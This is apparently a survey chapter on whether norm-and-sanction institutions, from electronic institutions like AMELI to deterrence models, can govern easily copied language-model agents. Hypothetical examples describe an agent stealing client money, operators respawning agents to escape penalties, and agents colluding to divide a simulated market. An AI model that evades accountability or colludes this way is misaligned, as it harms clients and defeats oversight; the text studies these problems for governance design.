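# Can institutions with norms and sanctions govern language-model agents that lack stable identities?

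## Language-model agents and why sanctioning them is hard

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model is a neural network that a company has trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions, write code or draft contracts. On its own, the model only produces text. When it runs in a loop with instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser or a payment service, it can also book flights, change a company's software or move money between accounts.

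People who act for others do so under institutions. An institution is a set of norms and roles with a procedure for recording, judging and responding to conduct. A norm is a rule about what someone in a given role must, may or must not do, and a sanction is a response to conduct, such as a fine, a lost rating, a suspension or removal. A broker who steals a client's money risks losing their licence, their reputation and much of their wealth. Computer scientists built similar arrangements for software long before language models could act. One example is electronic institutions, which are software that defines roles, interactions and norms for agents built by different parties.

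Most of those designs assume an agent that keeps one identity and has something to lose. A language-model agent may have neither. Its operator, the person or firm that deploys it and gains from what it does, can easily copy, reset, rename or discard it, so banning the agent may remove only a user name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for AI agents, that AI systems can "copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will".

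### What an agent consists of

The textbook definition of an agent, given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), is a language model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code around the model. The harness assembles the text that goes into the model, reads the output, runs any tool the output calls for, adds the result to the text and starts the cycle again. The cycle can repeat many times without a person steering it. To see what a sanction affects, however, we need to divide the agent more finely, into weights, instance, context, stored memory, harness and account.

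The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets inside the network. They are stored as files, and a copy behaves exactly as the original does. A developer that keeps its weights private can run many copies at once for different customers. A developer that publishes them cannot recall the copies other people have made. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, a comparison of language-model agents with older multi-agent systems, that typing a statement into a model does not change its weights. In their example, a user tells a model that Google has a new chief executive. The model can use the news for the rest of that session, but the next user gets an answer based on the old training. A lasting change requires fine-tuning, or further training on new data, which they describe as costly and complex. A reprimand is also a statement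 typed into a model, so it does not change the weights either.

An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context and memory. It has no fixed body, and Arbel and colleagues note that a single conversation can jump between computing chips in different parts of the world. Starting another instance is cheap even with a top model. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of two of its strongest models, gives a price of $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) read and $40 per million written. At that price, a new instance that reads 10,000 tokens of instructions and history and writes a 1,000-token reply costs 12 cents, and ending it is free.

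The model reads a context made up of the operator's instructions, the user's request, the steps so far and the results that tools have returned. This context serves as short-term memory and has a limited length. For longer-term memory, the harness saves material outside the model, such as records of past jobs or a library of working methods, and fetches it when needed. Both kinds of memory are plain data, so an operator can copy all of it to a new instance, or all of it except the entry that mentions a penalty. The new instance then keeps the skill without the record of the penalty, a separation that no human professional can manage. The harness is just as easy to copy and edit, and an operator can often keep it while replacing the model inside.

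The account is the agent's registration with a market, a bank or some other service. It includes a user name, login details, a way to pay and be paid, and perhaps a rating. The operator has less freedom here, because it cannot change a bad rating or move a good one to a new account without the service's help. It can still abandon the account, and how much it loses by doing so depends on what the service requires of newcomers.

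Nearly everything a market can do to an agent affects only its account and the money attached to it. The model's weights stay the same, and the penalty reaches the model only if a person or a program writes it into the context. A sanction can therefore change conduct in two ways. It can penalize the operator, who then restrains or replaces the agent, or it can appear in the text the model reads and change what the model does next. Programmers wrote the beliefs, goals and plans of older software agents explicitly, as Bădică and colleagues explain, so they could add a line setting how much a fine should count. Because a language model has no such line, researchers have to find out by experiment how it reacts to a fine.

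### Developer, operator, user and platform

Four parties are involved when an agent acts. The developer trains the model. The operator deploys the agent and benefits from it. The user gives the agent a task or is the person it acts for. The platform is the service where the agent acts, and its rules apply there. One firm can have more than one of these roles. For example, a company that sells a personal assistant built on its own model is both developer and operator.

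In the autumn of 2026, unvetted AI agents were getting into customers' accounts at American banks, and Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the banks trying to contain the risk, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. In many cases, customers had given an agent their user name and password, against the bank's terms of service, Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. The banks had trouble telling whether a person or an agent was using an account, and whether an agent had the customer's consent, according to Shrivastav in *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts*. Because the customer and the agent shared one account, the account no longer showed which of them had acted.

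By late November, major banks were warning customers that they might have to pay for their agents' mistakes, as Michelle reported in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Making customers liable gives them a reason to be careful about handing over a password. It puts much less pressure on the model's developer or the firm that wrote the harness, which are usually better placed to prevent the mistake.

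### How widely agents act for people

Agents that can pay are a recent consumer product. OpenAI announced personal agents named "dots" on September 29, 2026, as a rival to Meta's agent Muse. In November it released a "Wallet" that connects agents to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets them complete purchases within limits that the customer sets. Bisaha (2026), in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, reported that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the last weekend of November. Yet only 23% of adults trust AI to handle transactions for them, according to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. Some of that caution looks justified, because when Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

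The sums that agents spend are still small. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days of 2025, which would put the agents' share at roughly 0.05%. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many agent orders on the company's network as in the 2025 peak season. Stripe's figure is the better guide to size, because Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops and has an interest in the trend, and a multiple that large mostly reflects a 2025 figure close to zero.

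Companies already routinely copy agents on a scale that no human workforce could match. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic had 1,000 agents, all running an early version of one model and sharing a database, turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check line by line. One agent led, 999 assisted and no human directed them (Imperatrice, *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, 2026). The team finished in 30 hours. An earlier run with dozens of agents had taken 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026).

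If one of the 999 assistants had broken a rule, everyone would have known which company to hold responsible, since Anthropic ran them all. It is much less clear what it would mean to penalize the assistant itself, when 998 others ran on the same weights and the job would end the next day. Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which links an agent's action to a responsible human or firm, from thick identity, which marks off the agent as a lasting unit with coherent goals of its own.

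Anthropic expects the difficulty to spread. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes present institutions as "designed by and for people", and they rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. The company thinks dealings among agents could outnumber all dealings that involve people before anyone understands how to make them go well. Judging by the shopping figures, this forecast is still far from coming true in retail.

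### A market with $100 jobs

In a hypothetical online market, a client posts a job and entrusts $100 to an agent. If the agent does the job honestly, its operator earns a $6 fee. The agent could instead steal $70 of the client's money. When the theft is discovered, the market closes the account, but the operator can open a new one within minutes.

One theft brings in $64 more than one honest job, and about as much as twelve honest jobs together. Theft might still lose money for an operator who can only ever hold one account, because closure would end a stream of fees that could run to hundreds of jobs. But an operator who can open a new account the same afternoon loses only a few minutes and whatever advantage the old account's rating gave. The new instance costs cents, the stored memory of how to do such jobs transfers intact, and no client can tell that the same operator is behind the new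 account. Human swindlers change their names too, but Arbel and colleagues describe a new instance as "millions of times easier" to create than a stolen human identity or a manufactured corporate one. They offer no calculation for the figure, but a new instance is clearly far easier to create.

The $70 may be missing because the operator told the agent to steal it, because the operator carelessly gave vague instructions and had no checks, or because the model diverted it while pursuing a plan that nobody gave it or foresaw. Arbel and colleagues expect harm from all three sources. A penalty on the operator removes the profit from a theft the operator ordered and gives a careless operator a reason to check, but it does much less to prevent conduct that a reasonably careful operator could not have predicted.

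### What the question is

The question is whether institutions with norms and sanctions can shape the conduct of agents like these. In a market, this means whether such rules, records and penalties make thefts rarer than they would be otherwise, even though the agents are easy to copy and the accounts easy to replace. An institution that reduced thefts by influencing only the operators, without changing the models, would count as a success.

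Whether an agent deserves punishment is a separate matter, and so is whether it has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. A fine can reduce pollution even if no one has settled whether a company can feel guilt. Arbel and colleagues similarly want the law to give AI agents incentives of their own. They argue that agents pursue goals and adjust to costs, and say that their argument does not depend on consciousness or sentience. Others would keep the law focused on people. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom they quote as an opponent, held in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause injuries. The two sides disagree about who should bear a sanction, which depends largely on how often the operator can prevent the harm and does not require either side to have a theory of machine minds.

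This section begins with the institutions that computer scientists built for earlier software agents, which show how norms, monitors and penalties work in code. It then examines sanctions and the five conditions that deterrence depends on: detection, attribution, continuity, stake and response. Copying and renaming agents puts several of these conditions in doubt, so the section next considers what counts as one agent and what a reputation is worth when an agent can easily take a new name. It then turns to proposed repairs, including identifiers that tie an agent to a person or firm, deposits, and legal entities that can own property and lose it. It also reviews experiments from 2025 and 2026 on whether language models change their behaviour under sanctions and how well they report and judge one another. The section ends with rules that might work without anyone knowing who the agent is.

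## How electronic institutions and organisational models work

### Social laws

In the early 1990s, researchers at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Robots programmed separately get in each other's way, and no programmer can plan for every encounter. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) proposed that the programmers agree beforehand on social laws, which are restrictions that every programmer builds into their robot. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two robots collide head-on, and they don't need a traffic controller or a negotiation at each meeting.

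A badly chosen law takes away too much freedom. Shoham and Tennenholtz model a warehouse or supermarket as a square grid, and their first traffic law sends all robots around one fixed loop that passes through every square. This prevents collisions, but on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot that needs the square just behind it must make 9,999 moves. Their second law assumes that robots can sense others one square away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first. Robots can then take much more direct routes.

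They also considered giving each robot a unique number and its own time slots for moving, but rejected this because it was slow and because they wanted people to be able to add and remove robots without reprogramming the whole system. Their traffic laws don't depend on which robot is which.

Social laws include no penalties, because the theory assumes that every programmer obeys them and can count on the others to do so. That is plausible within one university department. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to follow. In the market with $100 jobs, "Do not take the client's money" would be such a law, because theft pays better than honest work.

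### Norms that an agent can break

Later designs dealt with open systems, in which agents from different makers come and go. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, expected such agents to be self-interested and sometimes fraudulent, so designers could no longer rely on obedience. They could instead use regimentation, which makes violations impossible within the system so that no punishment is needed, as a ticket barrier does for unpaid fares. The other option is enforcement, which allows violations to happen but detects and responds to them, as a ticket inspector does on a train.

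Many researchers want agents to be able to break norms, even though regimentation sounds better wherever it is available. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, reports three arguments for this. The first is that human law works that way, and software may have to do the job of a legal system. The second is that a norm can conflict with the purpose of the whole system, so that an agent contributes more by violating it. The third is that autonomy is pointless if an agent cannot choose to disobey. This last argument will not persuade anyone who runs a market, since a market loses nothing when theft is impossible. A more practical reason is that software can block only what passes through it, so it can reject a bid that is too low but cannot stop a seller from delivering bad fish.

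The difference between the two methods can come down to a few lines of code. García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Norm-Oriented Programming of Electronic Institutions*, keep a record of what each agent attempts to say (att) and a separate record of what the institution accepts as said (utt). One of their rules reads as follows, where I is a message, S is the meeting in which an agent sends it and W is the stage that the meeting has reached:

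att(S, W, I) ∧ per(S, W, I) ∧ ¬prh(S, W, I) ⇝ remove att(S, W, I), add utt(S, W, I)

An attempt becomes an accepted message if the agent has permission (per) and is under no prohibition (prh). A forbidden message therefore never takes effect, which is called regimentation. Two different rules cover messages that reveal information about a third party. One accepts the message whether or not a prohibition applies, and the other takes 10 points off the sender's reputation if one does. This is called enforcement, and the prohibition itself is the same as under regimentation.

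These designs use four kinds of norm, including prohibitions, permissions and obligations. A prohibition states what an agent must not do, a permission what it may do without a sanction, and an obligation what it must do, usually by some deadline. In the notation of De Vos (2025), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, an obligation specifies the action, the deadline and the violation that the system records if the deadline passes before the agent acts. Business contracts need more detail. Lopes Cardoso (2010), in *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*, treats an obligation as owed to a particular partner within a window of time, and lets that partner help monitor it.

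The fourth kind, the constitutive norm, has the form "X counts as Y". Saying "aye" at an auction counts as an offer to buy at the current price, and clicking a button on a shopping site counts as an offer too. Constitutive norms turn physical events into facts that exist only within the institution, such as an offer, a sale or a debt, rather than telling anyone what to do. The other norms then refer to those facts.

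De Vos also separates permission from institutional power, which is an agent's ability to create facts of this kind. A passer-by who shouts "aye" has no such power, so the shout doesn't count as a bid and there is nothing to punish. A registered buyer whose credit has run out may still have the power to bid but not permission, in which case the bid counts but is also a violation.

### Roles, scenes and transitions

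The first electronic institutions were modelled on the fish auctions of Spanish harbour towns such as Blanes. Traders there have to register before they bid, follow a fixed bidding procedure and settle their accounts afterwards. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona turned this arrangement into a general design with four main parts: roles, scenes, transitions and a record of obligations.

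A role, such as buyer, seller or auctioneer, is a standard pattern of behaviour that an agent must follow while it holds the role. Designers write rules for roles rather than individual agents because they do not know in advance which agents will take part.

A scene is a scripted meeting between agents, drawn as a diagram in which circles represent the stages of a conversation and arrows represent the messages that move it from one stage to the next. The script also specifies the stages at which each role may enter or leave, and the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role. In an example from d'Inverno and colleagues, an auction might require at least 3 bidders and allow at most 20. Some arrows represent time limits instead of messages. For example, the auctioneer may close the round after five seconds without a bid. Without these limits, one agent that stopped responding could hold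 up everyone else.

Each message has a type (such as "request" or "inform"), a sender and a receiver with their roles, content and a time. A message is admissible if it matches an arrow leading out of the current stage and meets any conditions on that arrow. In an English auction, each bid must be higher than the one before. Physical acts must also enter the system as messages. d'Inverno and colleagues compare this to correspondence chess, where a player makes a move by writing it down and sending it. An accepted message can also change stored values, as when a winning bid reduces the buyer's credit.

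Transitions are waiting points between scenes that direct agents onward according to their roles. Some hold agents back until all the required participants have arrived, while others let each agent choose where to go next. In Esteva and colleagues' example, traders gather in one meeting room. Once enough of them want to trade the same good, a manager opens a separate trading room, where each trader becomes a buyer or a seller. Many trading rooms can be open at once. The formal model of d'Inverno and colleagues requires that the agents leaving a transition be exactly those that entered it, so none can disappear or join partway through.

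While the institution is running, the software stores the list of participating agents, the state of every scene and transition, and all pending obligations. It stores each obligation as a triple of the agent's name, the message the agent must send and the scene in which the agent must send it, so every obligation belongs to a particular agent.

### ISLANDER and AMELI

Designers draw these diagrams in a program called ISLANDER, which saves the finished design as a file that other software can read. It also checks the design for some mistakes. d'Inverno and colleagues describe a faulty auction scene that the auctioneer can enter but never leave, which breaks the requirement that every role be able to reach an exit. ISLANDER checks only some of their formal model's requirements, so designers still have to check the rest by hand.

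AMELI runs the institution using the file from ISLANDER, and loading a different file turns the same software into a different institution. Inside AMELI, an institution manager admits agents and opens scenes, while each transition and each running scene has its own manager. Every participating agent also gets a governor, a small program that stands between the agent and everyone else. García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, compare governors to chaperons.

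An agent sends each message to its governor, which passes it to the scene manager. The scene manager checks whether the message is admissible at the current stage of the scene. If it is, the manager moves the scene to its next stage and sends the message to the receivers' governors, which deliver it. Otherwise the sender gets a notice of failure and the others receive nothing. Esteva and colleagues show a test run in which a buyer named BIGWire tried to order 0 units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejected the message because the specification ruled out such an order.

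AMELI does not inspect an agent's internals. To take part, an agent only has to open a communication channel and send messages in the right format, whatever programming language or internal design it uses. Designs from 2004 are therefore still relevant to language models. A language-model agent could replace BIGWire if its harness put its decisions into the required format, and AMELI would check its messages in the same way.

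However, the filter checks only the messages that pass through it. If the operators of two buyer agents agree by email to keep prices low, every message the agents send in the auction can still be admissible.

### A fish auction from entry to payment

Suppose an agent called b7 wants to buy a box of hake. The auction rules below come from García-Camino and colleagues' *Norm-Oriented Programming*, but the names and amounts are invented.

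The agent asks to enter as a buyer. The institution manager admits it and assigns it a governor. In the registration scene, the system records that b7 has €200 of credit. The agent then moves through a transition to the auction scene, which starts once at least three buyers are present.

The auctioneer calls a price of €100 for a box of fish and lowers it by €5 whenever a round passes without a bid. If the next price would be no higher than the seller's secret minimum, the auctioneer must withdraw the box. Buyer b7 bids at €80. If no other buyer bids, the auctioneer must announce that b7 has bought the box. If another buyer also bids €80, the bids collide, nobody gets the box, and the auctioneer must start again at a price above €96, which is 120% of €80.

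The outcome is different if b7 has only €50 of credit. One rule prohibits buyers from bidding more than their credit, and another fines a buyer 10% of the price if it does so and would have won. b7 would lose €8, leaving it with €42, and the auction would restart above €96. If the rule that blocks forbidden messages applied to bids, b7's bid would never count and the fine could never apply. The designer therefore has to choose between blocking the bid and fining it. Blocking is simpler here, since the system has the credit figure and can check it before accepting the bid.

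Five of the six auction rules place obligations on the auctioneer, who works for the institution. Much of such an institution's work is telling its own staff what to do next.

Once b7 has won, it has to pay. Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions*, write an obligation as a formula that links one message to another. In their notation, the norm for paying looks like this:

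uttered(auction, inform(x, auctioneer, y, buyer, sold(item, p), t)) → uttered(payment, inform(y, buyer, z, cashier, pay(item, p), t′)) ∧ t < t′

When the auctioneer tells a buyer in the auction scene that an item is sold at a certain price, the buyer must later tell the cashier in the payment scene that it is paying that price. AMELI splits a norm like this into two rules. For example, when a sale to buyer b7 at €80 is announced, the first rule adds the €80 debt to b7's pending obligations and creates the second rule, which deletes the debt when b7 pays.

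In the payment scene, b7 can ask for a statement of its purchases, ask for more credit, or pay. The institution can prohibit b7 from asking to leave until it has paid. In García-Camino and colleagues' *A Distributed Architecture*, for example, a buyer who owes 1,200 for a car may not ask to leave the payment scene.

The prohibition applies to a request to leave, but an operator can switch off the agent without making one. The record would still show that b7 owes €80, but nobody would be using the name b7 any more. The formula works only if the y that wins the auction is the same y that has to pay. In *Verifying Norm Consistency*, Esteva and colleagues assume a fixed set of unique agent identifiers. This prevents two agents from sharing a name, but one operator could still be behind several names, or the operator of b7 could return the next morning as b8, with no debts.

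### MOISE+, OperA and OMNI

Electronic institutions describe who may say what and when, while organisational models start from the organisation's goals. The best known organisational model, MOISE+, introduced by Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier in 2002, has three parts. The structural part specifies the roles and groups, who has authority over whom, how many agents can hold each role and which roles one agent may combine. The functional part breaks a shared goal into smaller goals and bundles these into missions. The normative part connects the other two by stating which roles must or may take on which missions.

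In a fish market, the structural part would specify one auctioneer and up to 20 buyers. The functional part would divide the goal of selling the day's catch into weighing, pricing, auctioning and collecting payment. The normative part would oblige whoever is auctioneer to run the auction. If the market later changed how it weighs fish, the designer could rewrite the functional part and keep the list of roles.

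MOISE+ distinguishes norms that the system regiments from those it does not. In its software, unlike in AMELI, agents talk to each other directly and share software objects called artefacts, such as a common task board. D'Inverno and colleagues explain that artefacts detect violations and the organisation's own agents decide how to respond. The researchers add that this covers only the equivalent of a single scene in their own model. Direct contact avoids the bottleneck of a central filter, but a violation in a private message between two agents can then go unnoticed.

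OperA, from Virginia Dignum's 2004 doctoral thesis, is designed for agents that have their own aims. The organisation defines its roles and objectives without reference to any particular agent. An agent that wants a role agrees to a social contract on how it will fill that role, and agents that work together make further contracts about the details. OMNI builds on OperA and connects general values to working code through several levels. In a market, for example, the value "trade fairly" might lead to the rule that no buyer may bid more than its credit, and then to a program that compares the bid with the credit. De Vos describes the difficult part as proving that the rules at one level agree with those at another.

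All these models rely on roles because a role exists before anyone fills it, so designers can write the rules in advance, and it remains when its holder leaves. Roles can also have authority over other roles and keep certain powers separate. In one of De Vos's examples, a trader who makes deals must never also settle them, because the same person could then hide a loss. Another rule allows an agent to be both a buyer and a seller, but not at the same time.

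Roles suit language-model agents well in that one instance can take over from another. d'Inverno and colleagues point out that actions in an institution have lasting consequences even if the agent remembers nothing, because the institution stores the state. If the instance acting as auctioneer crashes halfway through a sale, a new one can read the current stage and price and carry on, and buyers have no reason to care about the change. However, a role cannot pay a fine. If b7 disappears without paying, the market cannot collect the money from the buyer role.

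### Which parts need a lasting identity

AMELI can follow an agent for as long as it stays connected, because everything the agent says goes through one governor. This gives the agent an identity for a single session. Some parts of the design also need to recognize an agent that left and came back, or to establish that two agents present at the same time have different operators. The table shows what each part needs and what happens if an operator uses new or additional names.

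| Part of the design | What it needs to know | Effect of new or additional names |
|---|---|---|
| Message check | The stage of the scene and the sender's role | None |
| Role permission | The role the agent holds in this session | None, unless the role requires proof of a qualification |
| Obligation to pay | That the agent who pays is the one who bought | The debt stays with the abandoned name |
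| Fine | Who broke the rule, and where their money is | The market keeps only what it already holds |
| Loss of reputation | The agent's record from earlier sessions | The new name starts with a clean record |
| Expulsion | Whether a newcomer is someone it expelled before | The operator returns |
| Limit of 20 bidders | The number of agents in the scene | The limit holds, but one operator can fill most of the places |
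| One bidder per participant | Whether two agents have the same operator | One operator bids several times |
| Ban on combining two roles | Whether two agents have the same operator | One operator holds both roles through two agents |

Regimentation still mostly works when agents lack stable identities, because blocking a message requires only information about the present, but enforcement mostly fails because it has to link a penalty to something the agent did earlier. A designer can sometimes replace enforcement with regimentation. If buyers have to deposit credit beforehand and the system deducts the price at the sale, b7 never owes anything and its operator gains nothing by switching it off.

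Limits on the number of agents per participant are a separate problem, because they can fail even if nobody abandons a name. In the fish auction, the seller could secretly run one of the buyers. When b7 bids €80, the seller's buyer also bids €80. The rules treat this as an ordinary collision, so nobody pays a fine and the price restarts above €96. The seller takes some risk, since a sham buyer that bids alone has to buy the seller's own fish. But every message is admissible, so no message check can detect the trick.

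The classic designs could assume identity because they copied places that had already established it. De Vos describes an institution for distributing human organs and tissue, where an agent seeking admission must supply its identifier, the role it wants and a certificate from its hospital. The hospital exists outside the software and cannot quickly change its name. Fish traders likewise register with the auction house before they bid. A market open to anyone's language-model agent has no comparable organisation to certify the agents' identities.

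### Norms in ordinary language

The formulas above were written for programs that could not read ordinary language. The operator of a language model can instead put the norm in its instructions in plain words, such as "Do not bid more than you can afford." This is much easier to write than a formula, and it can cover cases that nobody foresaw. For example, an instruction to deal honestly covers a buyer that spreads a rumour that the hake is rotten, while a formal system has no rule about this unless somebody thought of rumours in advance.

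A norm written in ordinary language is less precise. The formal rule compares a credit figure with a bid, so it has only one possible result, whereas "afford" could refer to the money in the account, the budget for the day or what the buyer expects to earn by reselling the fish. Bădică and colleagues warn about this ambiguity in the messages that language-model agents exchange, and note that the older formal languages were meant to avoid such misunderstandings. In a norm, the ambiguity affects both the agent that has to follow the rule and whoever has to decide whether it did. Ambiguity can also be useful, because the formal rule excludes a buyer with €79 of credit and €1,000 arriving that afternoon, whom a sensible auctioneer might accept.

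Formal norms also let designers test an institution before it opens. *Verifying Norm Consistency* describes a method that searches for a complete run of the institution in which nobody commits a violation and no obligation remains open. If no such run exists, the agents cannot all comply with the norms, and the designer has to change them. The search can take exponentially long in the worst case, but it always finishes if the lists of agents, goods and prices are finite. There is no comparable test for norms written in English. A language model might well find contradictions in them, but failing to find any would not prove that the norms are consistent.

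A governor enforces a formal norm from outside the agent, so the norm applies whether or not the agent has read it. The effect of a norm written in the instructions depends on how the model interprets them. If the agent bids too much, it may have misunderstood the instruction, lost track of it in a long context or given more weight to another goal, and an observer can't tell which from the bid alone.

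A market can use both formulas and ordinary language for its norms. Prices, credit limits and deadlines fit into formulas, and an agent can submit its bid in a fixed format, just as it calls any other tool. A norm requiring honest descriptions of the fish has to stay in ordinary language. When agents are easy to copy and reset, such a norm has the advantage that every new instance reads it as soon as it starts, as long as the operator leaves it in the instructions.

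## What a sanction is and the five conditions it depends on

When an institution cannot block a violation, such as the delivery of bad fish, it can only respond afterwards. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) defines a sanction as a reaction to the violation of a norm, or to compliance with one, that is meant mainly to promote compliance. This definition includes praise and bonuses but excludes losses that simply follow from an act, so a buyer who overpays for hake and cannot resell it has not been sanctioned.

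Defining sanctions only by their effect on future compliance is slightly too narrow for a market, because a client who has lost $70 wants the money back whether or not that improves compliance. *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) includes compensation for the injured party among the uses of sanctions, and this broader usage is more convenient here.

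### What sanctions are for

Nardin and colleagues classify sanctions by six features, such as whether a recognized authority issues them and whether the target notices them. The most important feature for language-model agents is purpose, because different purposes require different things of the agent. A market might use a sanction to deter, incapacitate, correct, compensate or inform.

Deterrence works through the threat of a loss. A fine may lead an energy broker to improve its internal controls, and other brokers who hear of the fine may do the same.

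Incapacitation temporarily removes an agent's ability to break the norm, whereas regimentation removes it permanently. In one example from Nardin and colleagues, a regulator bars a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days. In the market with $100 jobs, freezing an account would incapacitate the agent that uses it.

Correction changes the violator so that it does better next time. An energy company might have to train its staff. A language-model agent's operator might have to rewrite the agent's instructions or add a check to the harness, and a developer could train the model further.

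Compensation repairs the harm. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) separates the repair that a violator must carry out from the punishment it must bear. A market that only requires repair may not deter anyone. Suppose it recovers the stolen $70 in four cases out of five and does nothing else. A thief then keeps $14 on average, more than the $6 fee for honest work. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on research into public services to list four remedies: sanctioning the responsible party, monetary compensation, redress (the client gets the promised service after all) and a guarantee that the failure will not happen again.

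Finally, a sanction can inform others about what the norm is. This is central to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), which defines a sanction as information from a social source that, once it enters an actor's context, makes a previously favoured action less likely than an alternative. Someone who only hears about the sanction can change their behaviour too. Nardin and colleagues report that Andrighetto and Villatoro, using a computer model, found that a penalty combined with a signal that the norm exists and deserves respect produced more compliance than the penalty alone.

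### From detection to penalty

Nardin and colleagues divide enforcement into five roles, which one agent or several can fill. A Detector notices an act and checks whether it violates or complies with a norm. An Evaluator decides whether to respond and how. An Executor carries out the decision. A Controller records the sanction and monitors whether the target behaves better afterwards. A Legislator uses these records to revise the rules.

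The model stores the official norms and their sanctions in one data store, De Jure, and the observed violations and applied sanctions in another, De Facto. The two can differ, for example if a market's rules provide for expulsion but its staff never expel anyone.

The Evaluator has some discretion over how to respond to a violation. In the researchers' example, three neighbours with solar panels pool their electricity because a broker pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and only 2 cents for less. Mary neglects her panel, it fails, and the pool falls short. John has had good experiences with Mary and lets the matter go. Joseph has no such experience, so he looks at how people usually respond and tells others that she is unreliable. John can be lenient only because he knows this is the same Mary he dealt with before. Likewise, forgiving a first mistake in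 a market requires knowing whether it is the first.

Evaluation can include a hearing. Cranefield and Oren describe three phases of accountability: the agent reports what it did, the other side questions it, and a judgment follows. A hearing lets the agent point out circumstances beyond its control. But the language-model instance that took the money may have ended before the hearing begins. The operator can give the logs to a new instance, but that instance can only interpret them, as any outsider could.

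Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, put part of this process into code. Their language, NPL(s), extends an older language for programming norms and keeps the rules for sanctions separate from the norms that trigger them. Designers can then attach one sanction to several norms, or make it depend on the circumstances. One of their rules reads:

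sanction-rule sr1(A,V): not emergency(A) -> sanction(A,fine(V))

In the accompanying example, an agent called alice has three seconds to complete a task. If it misses the deadline, this rule checks whether alice is in an emergency and, if not, records a fine of 20. An extra charge multiplies the fine by ten, to 200, and a second norm gives an agent called bob two seconds to apply it. If bob does nothing, another rule records that bob should leave the system.

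The NPL(s) interpreter only computes which sanctions are due. The entry "fine(20)" costs alice nothing until an agent, or the surrounding software, reads it and takes the money. The same holds for a fine that a market records against an operator's account.

Fornara and Colombetti distinguish between active and passive sanctions. An active sanction is something the violator has to do, such as paying a fine. A passive sanction is something the enforcer may do, such as lowering a rating or expelling the agent. In their version of a Dutch auction, where the price falls until somebody accepts it, an auctioneer who lowers the price late faces both kinds. The auctioneer must pay a fine to clear the violation, and the system may announce the new price itself and reduce the auctioneer's reputation. Collection can fail because an agent that has disappeared will not perform an active sanction. The enforcer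 can still apply a passive one, but it only affects things the institution controls.

Enforcers can also fail to sanction violators. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* describes meta-norms, which require agents to sanction both violators and those who let violators off. Fornara and Colombetti note that this chain of duties could go on forever, so the designer has to stop it somewhere. They suggest leaving some sanctions to the system itself, which has no discretion and so applies them every time unless the software fails.

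Yan and colleagues tested their design on the control software for a small yoghurt-bottling plant, but have not yet tested it on the physical plant. When a bottle contains too much or too little, the filling station's agent can make the valve agent adjust its estimate of the flow. After three violations in a row, it orders the valve to clean itself. After five, the agent that runs the plant can stop sending orders to that station or call a person to repair it. These sanctions correct or incapacitate, and none involves a fine. They are enough here because the valve cannot leave the plant and come back under another name.

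### When a threatened loss deters

A market open to strangers relies more on deterrence. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model in his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, which treats offenders as people who compare the expected benefits and costs of an offence, as they would with any risky choice. For someone who cares only about the average result, breaking a norm does not pay if

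pS ≥ G

Here p is the chance that the institution catches and penalizes the violator, S is what the violator then loses, and G is the gain from violating rather than complying. To deter the violation, S must be at least twice G if p is one half, and at least ten times G if p is one tenth. A somewhat smaller loss is enough to deter someone who dislikes risk. In theory, a market can save money by inspecting rarely and setting a large fine, because inspections are expensive and announcing a larger fine costs nothing.

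In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) apply the same condition to language-model agents that run competing firms in a simulated market. The firms can raise their profits by dividing the market instead of competing, and G is the extra profit per round from doing so. Here p is the chance that public evidence, such as the quantities each firm sells, triggers a penalty within the monitoring period, and S includes fines and the expected loss from suspension. The researchers point out that the condition does not require an agent to care about the norm, since a firm interested only in profit would also comply.

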